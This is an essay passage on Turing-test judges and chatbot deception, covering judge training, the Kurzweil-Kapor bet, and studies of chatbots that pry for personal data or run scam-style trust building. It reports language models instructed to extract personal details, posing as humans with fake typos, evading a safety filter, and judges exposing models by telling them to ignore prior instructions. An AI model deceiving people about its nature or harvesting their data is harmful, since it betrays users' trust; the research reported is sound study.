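A judge may know little about AI but a lot about the kind of life the machine claims to lead. In 2025 Segersven and Arminen published a Turing test among rock climbers. As Segersven and Henttonen summarise it, the language model had mastered climbing slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about bodily experience, such as fear, or about the discipline of training.

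But questions about the body are not generally a good test. They didn't help the Finnish judges, and Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective in the three-party games. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a lot of writing about experiences like being in love. The climbers probably had an advantage because they knew what fear on a rock face is like and could notice when an answer was slightly wrong.

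Knowing a community well can also mislead judges. In earlier imitation games, where people posed as members of a group they didn't belong to, judges caught the impostors most reliably by their language. When the Finnish judges tried to identify a machine by its language, this was their worst method. Similarly, psychiatrists' knowledge of paranoia didn't help them recognise PARRY from transcripts.

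### Training and pay

Judges normally get little chance to learn from their mistakes, because nobody tells them which verdicts were wrong. In the transcript study, readers did not improve over 50 conversations, and they received no feedback until the end.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of feedback on 254 native Czech speakers. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of a human text and had it continue in the same style. Participants saw about 100 words of this continuation beside a similar length of the real one, and chose which was human. Each judged 17 pairs, plus three attention checks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn whether they had been right either after every pair or only at the end.

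People who received feedback became significantly more accurate. Many participants had started with false ideas about how rigid or readable a machine's text would be, and feedback helped correct them. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Feedback largely removed this problem, which may be more useful than the gain in accuracy, because a teacher who knows she can't tell whether a machine wrote an essay is less likely to accuse an innocent student.

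Because participants were assigned to groups at random, this experiment is better evidence that people can learn than Russell and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of readers. But participants judged all the pairs in one sitting, so it doesn't show whether the gain lasted or would hold for a different model. Milička and colleagues also describe an earlier study that gave readers brief training first. Of the methods it tried, which included a list of good and bad cues, only training with examples significantly improved readers' performance.

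Russell and colleagues paid readers $2 per article, which rewards finishing the work more than getting it right, and the Finnish participants entered a raffle for gift cards. A bonus for each correct verdict might lead judges to ask harder questions instead of making small talk. But the judges who mistakenly trusted slang were already trying to be right, and a bonus wouldn't correct that mistake.

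### A two-hour interview

The most demanding design for human judges comes from a bet. In *Bet 1* (2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none would, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity. The bet needed a definition of passing that both sides accepted, so KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) introduced the rules.

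In Ray Kurzweil's Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor, three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the rule that each interview lasts two hours, which makes eight hours for each judge and 24 in all. To win, the computer must convince two of the three judges, according to the Daily Dot.

Two hours would give judges far more text than any of the games above, and a persona that works for five minutes may not stay consistent for that long. But three judges are very few. If the computer fools each judge independently with probability p, it fools at least two of them with probability

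$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

A computer that fooled only one judge in five would still pass about 10% of the time, and would have a 42% chance of passing at least one of five such trials. A computer that fooled 73% of judges would pass 82% of the time. A panel therefore reduces errors when individual judges are usually right, but increases them when judges are usually fooled.

The majority vote of Russell and colleagues' experts was wrong about only one article in 300, because the experts looked for different clues and were rarely wrong about the same article. A majority vote would not have protected a panel of Finnish judges who all trusted spoken Finnish.

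The bet is still unsettled, because only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers it, can decide it. Kurzweil didn't claim victory after Eugene Goostman's success in 2014. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims that a computer had passed. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether an AI would pass this particular test. The question was still open in October 2025, and forecasters gave an 85% chance that one would.

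### What experimenters have yet to try

Experimenters have tested live judges in longer games and in games with no time limit, and neither reliably protects them against a well-prompted model. Feedback and majority voting have made people harder to fool, but only people reading finished texts. Two-hour interviews, bonuses for correct verdicts and training for live judges remain proposals.

Teaching judges to ask stranger questions might also help. In the three-party games, Jones and Bergen found that judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Few judges did this, and they may have been better judges anyway, so an experiment would have to assign the tactic at random to show whether it helps.

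Feedback in live games may be the most promising of these ideas, because a judge who kept learning that the slang had come from the machine would probably stop taking slang as a sign of a human. But the people who write the prompts can learn from the same games, as Jones and Bergen did.

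## Do people give chatbots personal information?

Judges in a Turing test lose nothing by giving a wrong verdict, but someone who mistakes a chatbot for an admirer may give it personal information. In December 2007, several news outlets reported that a Russian program called CyberLover was collecting phone numbers and photographs. People still cite it as a chatbot that fooled the public, although there is very little evidence that it fooled anyone. Later experiments are more informative. In the largest one described here, all the participants knew they were talking to a machine.

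### CyberLover

The sellers advertised a program that would flirt with women in chat rooms and store whatever they revealed. According to Reuters' *Russian Bot Stalks Chat-Room Women* (2007), they said it could talk to ten women at once and persuade them to hand over phone numbers. A buyer could change the settings to attract men instead, or to send people to a particular website. The sellers also claimed that no woman had realised she was talking to a program. BetaNews' *Seductive Russian chat bot tries to steal your private data* (2007) gives a price of $24.95 and a speed of four to six contacts in half an hour, while Naughton's *Russian virus could infect the world* (2007) gives a speed of 10 to 20.

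PC Tools, an Australian security software company, warned that identity thieves could use CyberLover, which compiled a report on each person with a name, contact details and photos. The company had something to gain from a new threat, and one of its vice presidents told Fried (2007), in *Warning sounded over 'flirting robots'*, that it had learned of the program only that week. He had no exact statistics on how many people were using it and thought it was "early on".

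None of these reports gives the number of victims, names a victim or quotes a conversation. They also disagree on whether the program was in use. Fried writes that it was circulating in Russian chat forums, and Naughton mentions attacks in Russia, but Reuters says it would not go on sale until around 15 February 2008. BetaNews found that the sellers' website was a single page of dead links. One of the sellers' employees told Reuters that the program could learn only what people were willing to tell it. That is a weak defence of a program designed to deceive people about what it is, but it isn't an admission that the program had fooled anyone.

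The sellers would have had difficulty verifying the claim that nobody had guessed, because a woman who recognised a program would probably just stop replying. The number of contacts is also uninformative without the number of people approached.

Some readers were sceptical at the time. In a two-sentence post, *New Identity Theft Tool*, the security expert Bruce Schneier remarked that he had thought ELIZA was "so 1960s" (Schneier, 2007). A reader commented that all the coverage went back to a single report, and asked whether anybody had confirmed it. Liston (2007) treated the story as a joke in *Perhaps there's something wrong with me*, and said he had long suspected that some colleagues he knew only from a chat room were scripts.

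The claim became stronger as people repeated it. According to PC Tools' announcement, which InformationWeek's *Beware of 'Flirting Robots'* reproduces, the program's creators say that victims can't distinguish it from a human being. Fried's report attributes much the same claim to PC Tools itself. A post on a website about chatbots then copied Fried's sentence, added that the program "almost passes the Turing test", and dropped the "almost" from its headline, *russian chatbot passes turing test*. Nobody had run a test at any stage. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General also cited the Reuters story in a warning to the public.

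CyberLover probably remains popular in discussions of the Turing test because, unlike laboratory tests, it seems to involve people who have something to lose and haven't been warned that they might be talking to a chatbot. A writer for iTWire (2007) worried that people might reveal valuable information because they believed they were talking to another human. The worry is reasonable, but CyberLover provides no data on it. Even a genuine list of users' phone numbers wouldn't show whether those users believed they were talking to a human.

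### A trial of chatbots that pry

Much better evidence comes from a randomised trial by Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They built twelve chatbots and analysed conversations with 502 people, each of whom talked to only one. The participants came from Prolific and had all used chatbots before. They knew they were talking to an AI, but not that most of the chatbots had instructions to collect personal information. The researchers told them this at the end and let them withdraw their data.

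The twelve chatbots combined three language models with four strategies. The models were small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, and a much larger version of Llama 3. Participants could talk about whatever they liked. Afterwards, software searched each conversation for 103 kinds of personal information and counted the items it found.

| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Personal information collected | Confirmed cases of false answers, out of 40 |
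|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted normally | Almost none | 3 |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal details | Most | 16 |
| User-benefit | Helped with the user's request, then asked | Most | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Also gave sympathy, told stories of similar experiences and promised confidentiality | Less than direct or user-benefit, more than benign | 4 |

The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected similar amounts. All the other differences between strategies were statistically significant.

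People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They mentioned health conditions and income less often. Much of this is what people tell strangers, but some participants shared more private details. One participant asking for honeymoon advice said that the couple had met at 16 and that the participant's mother still opposed the marriage.

The benign chatbots rarely asked for personal details, so the gap between them and the rest mainly shows that people give such details when asked. The chatbots using the other three strategies asked about equally often, which makes them more useful to compare. Of these, the reciprocal chatbots got less information, but participants found their questions more relevant and justified, and saw less risk to their privacy.

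Participants showed discomfort in about 34% of conversations with direct chatbots and 19% of those with user-benefit chatbots. One participant compared the experience to an interrogation. Zhan and colleagues found no discomfort with the reciprocal chatbots, although one participant asked why the chatbot wanted this information when it was "just an AI". A few others found the reciprocal chatbots' stories of shared experience fake because they knew a machine was telling them.

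### False answers and failed predictions

Some participants protected themselves by lying or giving vague answers. One gave a first name that they said was "fictitious for safety reasons", and others gave only an age range or a continent. To check what people said about their own honesty, Zhan and colleagues compared some answers with the details participants had given Prolific. Among people whose answers could be checked, 40 of the 41 who said they had lied had done so, and 17 of the 20 who said they had told the truth had done so.

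The 40 confirmed liars had mostly talked to direct or user-benefit chatbots. The table doesn't show rates of lying, because the researchers sampled people who had already admitted to it. People who talked to a benign chatbot also gave few checkable details. But the difference between the reciprocal chatbots and the direct and user-benefit ones matches participants' own reports. Many lied about details that the researchers could already see on Prolific, which suggests that they were wary of the chatbot and not just of the researchers.

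Zhan and colleagues had made four predictions.

1. Chatbots with instructions to collect personal information would collect more than benign ones. They did.
2. The user-benefit strategy would collect the most. It collected no more than the direct one, perhaps because over half of the direct chatbots also helped with the user's request first, without instructions to do so.
3. Among the three strategies for collecting information, people would see the reciprocal one as the least risky and the most trustworthy. The researchers count this as confirmed. The result for risk is clear, but on trust the reciprocal chatbots were reliably ahead only of the direct ones.
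4. The larger model would collect more than the smaller ones without seeming riskier or less trustworthy. This was partly right. It did collect more, and ratings of risk and trust hardly changed, but people felt that it asked for too much. It tended to ask several questions at once.

Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective because it collected fairly honest information without raising much suspicion. They may be right, but the direct chatbots collected more items. Nobody counted how many of those were true, so asking directly might still produce more true facts.

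The researchers also gave 50 new people an optional form that promised a more personal chatbot in return for details about themselves. Only 12 (24%) filled in any of it, and four of those gave false information. The researchers compared these results with two of the chatbot groups. In both, at least 93% of participants disclosed something, and they answered on average 84% of the chatbot's personal questions in one group and 88% in the other.

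Zhan and colleagues compare these last figures with the 6% who completed every field of the form. That isn't a fair comparison, because someone can answer most questions without answering all of them. But no field can have had a response rate above 24%, so the chatbots still did far better than the form. One reason may be that a person can refuse the whole form by pressing a button once, but has to refuse a chatbot at every question.

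The trial lasted one session, and some participants may have trusted the chatbot because a university was running it. Other evidence suggests that people confide in chatbots even without that reassurance. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which users had revealed medical records and payslips, although ChatGPT was not designed to ask for them.

### Would they have told a person more?

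Zhan and colleagues had no human interviewer for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether people were more or less open because they knew they were talking to a machine. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues tested this by changing only what people believed. People had a health interview with an animated character on a screen. Some believed a person was controlling the character, and others believed it was fully automatic.

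Participants who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid of disclosing personal information and tried less hard to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. So in this experiment, mistaking the machine for a person would have made people more guarded.

People probably disclose more to a machine because it doesn't judge them. This matters for questions about drinking or depression, but hardly at all for questions about hobbies. Consistent with this, Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler (1996) combined 39 studies and found that people disclosed more when a computer collected the answers, particularly if the information was sensitive and the alternative was a face-to-face interview. The effect was smaller in the more recent of these studies, so the privacy of a computer may have impressed people less as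 they got used to computers.

In 2017, Lucas and colleagues followed up their experiment with a study of soldiers who had just returned from Afghanistan. The soldiers reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to an animated interviewer than on either the army's official questionnaire, which went on their records, or an anonymous version of it. A second, larger group showed a similar result, but it was not statistically significant. Fear of consequences can't explain why soldiers reported more to the interviewer than on the anonymous form. Perhaps a conversation draws out more than a list of questions does, as it did in the trial by Zhan and colleagues.

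Annabell Ho, Jeffrey Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) studied how disclosing something affects people afterwards. Their 98 participants each chatted online with a person, but the researchers told some of them that their partner was a chatbot. Participants benefited about as much from talking about their feelings whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a person. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference. Because the researchers told participants whether to discuss feelings or facts, it is also better evidence about the benefits of disclosure than about people's willingness to disclose.

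These experiments all predate ChatGPT. A user in 2026 may still feel that the program won't judge them, but worry that the company that runs it will keep the conversation. That worry could make some people more guarded with a machine than with a person.

### A week with a scammer's script

A romance-baiting scammer befriends or courts someone by text message for weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. Many of the people who write the messages are trafficking victims held in compounds in Southeast Asia. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on finding targets and winning their trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

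The researchers asked about AI in 34 of the later interviews, and all 34 people said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate, to polish their style and to draft replies, which they copied into the chat. None of the insiders described a scam that a language model ran from beginning to end. The main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the model. A target who believes there is a person at the other end is therefore usually right, even if a model wrote the messages, but is wrong about who that person is and what they want.

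Gressel and colleagues tested whether a program could win trust without a human operator. They recruited 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, who believed they were taking part in a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each, over seven days. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program built on two language models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program made small typing errors, delayed its replies and restarted the conversation after a long silence. Both partners followed similar plans for building a friendship, and the researchers kept the conversations platonic.

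At the end of the week, volunteers rated the program higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004), feelings of connection (p = 0.020) and overall trust (p = 0.007). They also rated it higher on reliability and on a scale designed for trust in online communication, but chance could more easily explain those two differences (p = 0.076 and p = 0.085).

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a substitute for the fake investment platform. The program succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the human partners with 18%, or roughly ten people against four. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but with so few people, that depends on how many of the four also installed the program's app. Only volunteers who installed one app and not the other show which partner was more persuasive. If all four installed both, six people installed only the program's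 app and none installed only the human's. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If only three installed both, the split is seven to one and the chance is 7%, above the usual 5% limit for significance.

The two partners also recommended different apps. The person suggested a puzzle game, and the program suggested a productivity tool, which some volunteers may have found more useful.

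The comparison of trust has a similar weakness. The human partners were university staff or students who participated as part of their regular work. They didn't have a scammer's months of practice, and they didn't face the threats that trafficked workers do.

Volunteers also sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the program. One described it as a very good listener, and another found its company "almost addictive". More conversation may have produced more trust, in which case a person who wrote as often and as warmly might have earned just as much. Whatever the reason, such a program would be useful to a scammer because it can give this much attention to many people at once.

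Some volunteers doubted during the week that their partner was human, usually because its replies seemed so knowledgeable. One asked whether their partner was using AI, and believed the reply that it was typing between work projects. When the program forgot a volunteer's name, the volunteer accepted its apology for being forgetful. Nearly everyone who had doubts concluded that their partner was human.

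The researchers then revealed that one of the two partners was a program, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. This bias could explain why the signs seemed clear afterwards, but not why the volunteers were right. Guessing would produce 20 or more correct answers only about once in 16,500 attempts.

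After a week of conversation, the volunteers had in effect become judges in a three-party test. Their accuracy of 91% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9. The true accuracy could be as low as 71%, which is still much better than chance. The volunteers apparently had enough evidence to identify the program but didn't use it until someone told them there was one. This is the clearest sign so far that unwarned users and warned judges can reach very different conclusions from the same conversations.

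Software that screens messages may not help either. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial filters on 250 romance-baiting conversations they had generated. One filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of tax scams but only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and those were false alarms set off by innocent remarks. Filters have little to detect in the early weeks of such a scam because the conversation looks like friendship.

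### When the mistake matters

The volunteers' trust may have depended on believing that their partner was human, but the experiment can't show this because it had no group that knew about the program from the start. It measured trust and whether the volunteers installed an app, and didn't count the personal details they shared. Zhan and colleagues did count personal details, but everyone in their trial knew that the chatbot was a machine.

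Still, the trial by Zhan and colleagues shows that people don't need to mistake a chatbot for a person before they tell it about themselves. Weizenbaum's secretary, who wanted to be alone with a program she had watched him write, is an early example. Most people will answer an ordinary question if it seems relevant and the chatbot asks politely. Lucas and colleagues' results suggest that believing a human is listening can even make people less likely to share embarrassing facts.

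Mistaking a chatbot for a person matters more when people disclose something for a reason that only applies to a person. Someone gives an admirer a phone number in the hope of a call or a meeting, and has no such reason to give it to a program. Epstein would hardly have written to "Ivana" for months if he had known she was a chatbot. If CyberLover worked at all, it was probably because people thought it was a person, and the same may be true of a romance scam run entirely by a language model.

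A legal duty to disclose a bot would therefore protect some people much better than others. It could end a false romance if the scammer obeyed it. It would have made no difference to the participants who told Zhan and colleagues' chatbots their age, job and family troubles, because they already knew they were talking to a machine, though not the purpose of its questions.

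## Do fallible judges defeat the Turing test as evidence of intelligence?

Turing offered his game as a way of deciding whether machines can think. Many people now regard it as useless for that purpose because humans are so easy to fool. At the October 2025 London meeting marking the 75th anniversary of his paper, the computer scientist Wendy Hall said Turing had "overestimated the intelligence of human beings". The philosopher Peter Millican, Communications of the ACM reported, thought ELIZA had somewhat undermined the test by showing how easily people are deceived.

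We can set out the objection in three steps.

1. People readily credit simple programs with minds.
2. So a program with no intelligence can get judges to call it human.
3. So when judges call a machine human, this doesn't show that the machine is intelligent.

Step 1 supports step 2 less than it seems to. People can credit a program with a mind and still know that it is a program, as most of ELIZA's users did. A judge who felt that ELIZA understood her could still answer "machine", and when ELIZA played against real people in the three-party games, judges picked it as the human only 23% of the time. Judges' actual mistakes support step 2 better. In 1991, for example, half of the Boston panel took a program for a human even though it sometimes returned mangled copies of their own sentences.

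Step 3 depends on what "show" means. The objection succeeds if a pass is supposed to prove intelligence. But a pass could still be evidence of intelligence, just as a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off when someone makes toast is still a reason to check the kitchen. Critics who reject this weaker claim would have to argue that unintelligent machines pass about as often as intelligent ones.

### Gunderson, Hayes and Ford, and Marcus

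Jones and Bergen trace the worry about judges to the philosopher Keith Gunderson, who published a parody of Turing's game in 1964. A judge puts his foot through a hole in a wall, someone on the other side steps on his toe, and the judge has to say whether a man or a woman did it. A box of rocks with an electric eye then takes the man's place and drops a rock whenever a foot appears. The judge may guess wrong as often as before, but nobody would conclude that the box is good at imitation.

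Gunderson's judge is fooled because a squashed toe gives too little information for anyone to do better, not because the judge is gullible. So a judge's mistake counts in a machine's favour only if the judge had a fair chance of noticing the difference. Turing's own sample questions, which asked for a sonnet and for the reasons behind a choice of word, would give a judge that chance. Asking "What did you do this morning?" would give the judge much less information.

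The AI researchers Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), put more of the blame on the judge. They argued that if a machine passes, either its intelligence is genuine or the judge was "not clever enough to ask sufficiently telling questions". To determine which, we would need to know what the telling questions are, and that means deciding what counts as good evidence of intelligence. Turing had hoped his test would let us avoid that argument.

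Hayes and Ford also noticed that judges' standards change. Some people found ELIZA quite humanlike when it first appeared, but judges in the Loebner contest dismissed many programs as soon as they noticed any resemblance to it. One winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford thought that a contest like this would produce an "artificial con artist" instead of an artificial intelligence. Thirty years later, the persona prompts with instructions to use slang and spelling mistakes look very much like the trickery they had in mind.

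Two of their other complaints have held up less well. They said the game can detect only complete success, so researchers can't use it to measure progress. But machines' win rates in the three-party games ranged from 21% to 73%, so the game can show degrees of success. They also said half the human population would fail, since the judge must call one of the two players a machine. This would be true only if the machine were as convincing as the average person and each person's result depended on a single game. ELIZA didn't meet the first condition, since people won 77% of their games against it.

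In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus calls the Turing test "a test of human gullibility". The chatbot Eugene Goostman succeeded by changing the subject, asking questions and making jokes whenever it was out of its depth. Marcus predicted in 2014 that these methods would lead nowhere, and a decade later he says that Goostman contributed nothing of lasting value to AI. He accepts that today's language models are better systems, but thinks they still pass largely through tricks.

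Marcus also claims that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no persona. This is true only of GPT-4o, which scored 21% to ELIZA's 23%. The two were never in the same game, and chance could easily explain a gap that small. But a tie supports his argument almost as well as a defeat, because GPT-4o can do vastly more than ELIZA and a good test of intelligence should have separated them. Even GPT-4.5 without a persona, at 36%, did not score reliably higher than ELIZA in either group of participants when Jones and Bergen analyzed each group separately.

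Marcus would replace the Turing test with what he calls a comprehension challenge, in which a machine watches a new television programme and answers questions about it. No judge would have to guess who is human. Nobody has built the challenge in full, and he estimates it could cost $25 million or $50 million.

### A machine that would fool perfect judges

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block raised an objection that would hold even if judges never made a mistake. He imagined a machine in which programmers had stored a sensible reply to everything a judge could type at any point in a conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far in its table and prints the reply listed there. Even the cleverest judge couldn't expose it, yet Block thought it would have "all of the intelligence of a toaster" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

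Better judges would at least partly answer Gunderson's and Marcus's complaints, but not Block's, because he rejects the idea that behaviour alone could ever guarantee intelligence.

Some philosophers reply that the machine would have a little intelligence after all, since it does process information. A more popular reply is that nobody could build it. If the judge can choose among m sensible messages at each turn, a table for n turns needs about

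$$m^n$$

entries. With only 1,000 possible messages and 50 turns, that is already 10¹⁵⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The computer scientist Drew McDermott put the figure for 50 exchanges at about 10²²²⁷⁸. Turing's remarks in the 1952 broadcast suggest the same reply, according to Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. We couldn't store such a table, and if we could, the machine would need years to find each answer.

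The reply works much less well for short games. Four turns with 1,000 possible messages at each turn need only 10¹² entries, which would fit on a few hard disks at 50 bytes each. Real judges might type far more than 1,000 different things, so this isn't a practical way to win, but stored phrases work best in conversations like a few minutes of small talk.

A language model can't be Block's machine. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion adjustable numbers, far too few for a table of every conversation, and it can answer sentences that nobody has typed before, so it must compute its replies from something far more compact. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that ruling out the giant table doesn't rule out every other way of simulating intelligence without having it, so critics can accept that language models aren't lookup tables and still deny that they think.

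### How much a pass is worth

James Moor, another philosopher, has argued since 1976 that a pass is inductive evidence that a machine is intelligent, as footprints are evidence that someone walked by. Later discoveries can overturn the conclusion. His example is finding out that a person had been secretly operating the machine by remote control. This reply is strong because it claims little. Moor can admit that judges make mistakes, since we still listen to witnesses in court even though they make mistakes too.

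Bayes' rule lets us calculate how much the mistakes matter. Let p be our belief, before the test, that the machine is intelligent. Let a be the chance that an intelligent machine would pass and b the chance that an unintelligent one would. After a pass, our belief should be

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose that 10% of machines are intelligent (p), and that judges pass 80% of the intelligent ones (a) and 20% of the unintelligent ones (b). Out of 1,000 machines, 80 of the 100 intelligent ones pass, and so do 180 of the 900 unintelligent ones. So 80 of the 260 machines that pass, or about 31%, are intelligent. Now suppose that lax judges pass 60% of the unintelligent machines. Then 540 of those pass, and only 80 of the 620 machines that pass, or about 13%, are intelligent.

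| Judges (invented figures) | Intelligent machines that pass | Unintelligent machines that pass | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Lax | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| Unable to tell the difference | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Misled by the wrong cues | 50% | 60% | 8% |

Gullible judges weaken the evidence, but a pass becomes worthless only when intelligent and unintelligent machines pass equally often. Lax judges would presumably pass more of the intelligent machines too, but even if they passed every one, our confidence that a passing machine is intelligent would rise only to 16%.

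The last row covers the possibility that a pass should slightly lower our belief that the machine is intelligent. In the three-party games, judges who picked a witness as human because it didn't know something were often right. An intelligent machine that showed what it knew would do badly with such judges, while a less intelligent one could pass by saying very little.

Repeated passes would strengthen the evidence. Under the careful judges' figures, two independent passes would raise belief from 10% to 64%. With lax judges, it would take eight to reach about 53%. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that enough long games with skilled and varied participants can make a lucky pass as unlikely as anyone wishes. But repetition doesn't correct mistakes that judges share. If eight panels all believe that machines can't use slang, the eighth pass adds little evidence to the first. This is a real danger,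 because judges in California and Finland trusted casual language in much the same way.

The hardest number to estimate is b, the chance that an unintelligent machine passes, because we would need to test machines that everybody agrees are unintelligent. ELIZA is one, and it failed badly. But critics worry about fluent programs with no understanding, and they and their opponents disagree about whether GPT-4.5 is one. They will therefore also disagree about whether its 73% pass rate is evidence that b is high or that a, the chance that an intelligent machine passes, is high.

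### Would harder questions save the test?

Daniel Dennett thought that b would be tiny if judges did their job properly. His 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?" compares the Turing test to a quick test of whether a city is great. A city passes if a visitor on a randomly chosen day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A dull town could pass by spending its entire budget on these few things, but hardly any town would, so a city that has them all almost certainly has much else besides. Dennett thought the same was true of conversation. Explaining why a judge's joke is funny, for example, takes so much knowledge of people and the world that a program relying on tricks could not keep up for long.

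This is the best answer to anyone who cites ELIZA or Eugene Goostman, because neither could have passed as human when asked such questions. But a quick check is reliable only as long as nobody prepares for it, and the people who write persona prompts do prepare. Jones and Bergen chose theirs by trying out several.

A little surprisingly, though, their winning prompt described a 19-year-old who likes video games, doesn't know much about the world or pretend to, and mostly answers in fewer than five words. This character mainly hid things that GPT-4.5 could do, whereas Eugene's excused things that the program couldn't. A judge learns little about intelligence in either case, because very short answers from clever and stupid machines look much alike.

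The judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, so the 73% result doesn't refute Dennett, whose claim was about judges who probe. But hardly anyone has run the test he defends. Giving judges more time doesn't turn the usual test into his, since GPT-5 with a persona still won 59% of its games when judges had 15 minutes.

In 1985, Dennett could assume that a question which exposed the machine would do so by revealing a lack of understanding, but judges can now identify machines in other ways. The most effective approach in the three-party games was to type something bizarre or tell the witness to ignore its earlier instructions. When a model obeys, the judge learns something about how companies train models to follow instructions, but not much about whether the model can think. If a judge asked today's models to explain a joke, they would probably do it well, and the judge might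 recognise the machine because its explanation was unusually thorough.

### Does a human opponent correct for gullibility?

In a 2011 article, Diane Proudfoot called people's readiness to see minds in machines the "forensic problem of anthropomorphism" and argued that Turing's design solves it. The judge knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine trying to deceive her, so she has a reason to resist her first impression. If she still sees a mind in everything that talks, she will see one in both witnesses, and this gives the machine no advantage.

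The argument is correct for that kind of gullibility, for the same reason that a judge's threshold cancels out in a forced choice. Generous judges could have inflated GPT-4's 54% in the 2024 two-party test, but not GPT-4.5's 73% in the three-party test.

Judges can also have false beliefs about what machines are like, and a second witness doesn't correct those. The Finnish judges who trusted colloquial language could compare the two answers, and the contrast between a formal answer and a casual one may even have made them more confident in the wrong choice. So Proudfoot's reply addresses the problem of judges who are too trusting, but not the problem of judges who are misinformed.

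Jones and Bergen also rely on the human opponent, since a model wins a game only by seeming more human than a particular real person. They conclude that models may fail for superficial reasons but "cannot succeed on the basis of these tricks alone". This argument has some merit, because the person in the other window has real memories and opinions and can answer almost any question about ordinary life, so a program with nothing but tricks ought to lose. ELIZA did lose, and both models with a persona did significantly better than it among students and among Prolific workers.

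GPT-4.5 lost most of its games when it had no persona, which weakens this reply. Replacing ELIZA with GPT-4.5 without a persona lowered the judges' d′ by 0.53, and adding the persona, a page about style and character, lowered it by a further 1.38.

This comparison isn't entirely fair to the model, since ELIZA couldn't have used the page, and staying in character while a stranger asks whatever they like is also an ability. Jones and Bergen don't think it matters whether we credit the model or the people who wrote its prompt. They point out that ELIZA's programmer also deserves some credit for its occasional wins, and that a company could train a model to behave this way without any prompt. That seems right about who deserves the credit, but it leaves open whether the judges were responding to intelligence or to stylistic details such as lower-case letters.

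Researchers could test this by giving ELIZA, or a very small language model, the same slang, missing full stops and delays, and measuring how far its win rate rises. If ELIZA then won 45% of its games, there would be little left to attribute to intelligence. If it stayed near 23%, Jones and Bergen's claim would be much more convincing than it is now.

### Could the judges be right by definition?

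So far everyone has assumed that a machine either is or isn't intelligent and that judges may get it wrong. Proudfoot denies that Turing saw it this way. In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we consider something intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He then described a small version of his game, in which a poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person who follows written rules, and may find it quite difficult to tell which.

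*An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (Proudfoot, 2022) compares intelligence on this reading to colour. On one common view, a ripe tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight in normal light, and there is no further fact about its redness that they could all have missed. Proudfoot's version of Turing's criterion is that a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average judge in an unrestricted game in the actual world. The words "in the actual world" exclude Block's machine, which nobody could build.

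If she is right, the gullibility objection is much weaker. It assumes that judges are bad at detecting something inside the machine or in its behaviour, but on her reading the judge's response is part of what makes the machine intelligent. A single credulous judge could still be wrong, as a colour-blind person can be about the colour of a tomato, but average judges in the right conditions couldn't all be mistaken. She thinks Moor misses this, because he says only that intelligence is whatever success in the game is evidence for.

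Proudfoot isn't committed to saying that GPT-4.5 with a persona thinks. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, no test reported by the time of its entry had met Turing's conditions, and judges have done far better in stricter games. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), for instance, judges correctly identified an older model more than 90% of the time. Proudfoot also needn't say that GPT-4.5 stops thinking when someone deletes its prompt, because her criterion makes success sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

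The judges' stated reasons are a bigger problem for Proudfoot's argument. Her criterion requires a machine to appear *intelligent*, but judges only have to say which witness is *human*. It was natural to treat these as the same thing in 1950, because no machine could hold a conversation. In the three-party games, one judge took ELIZA for the human because "I don't think AI would be so rude". That judge wasn't responding to apparent intelligence, so the verdict shouldn't count under her criterion.

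### What else a pass could measure

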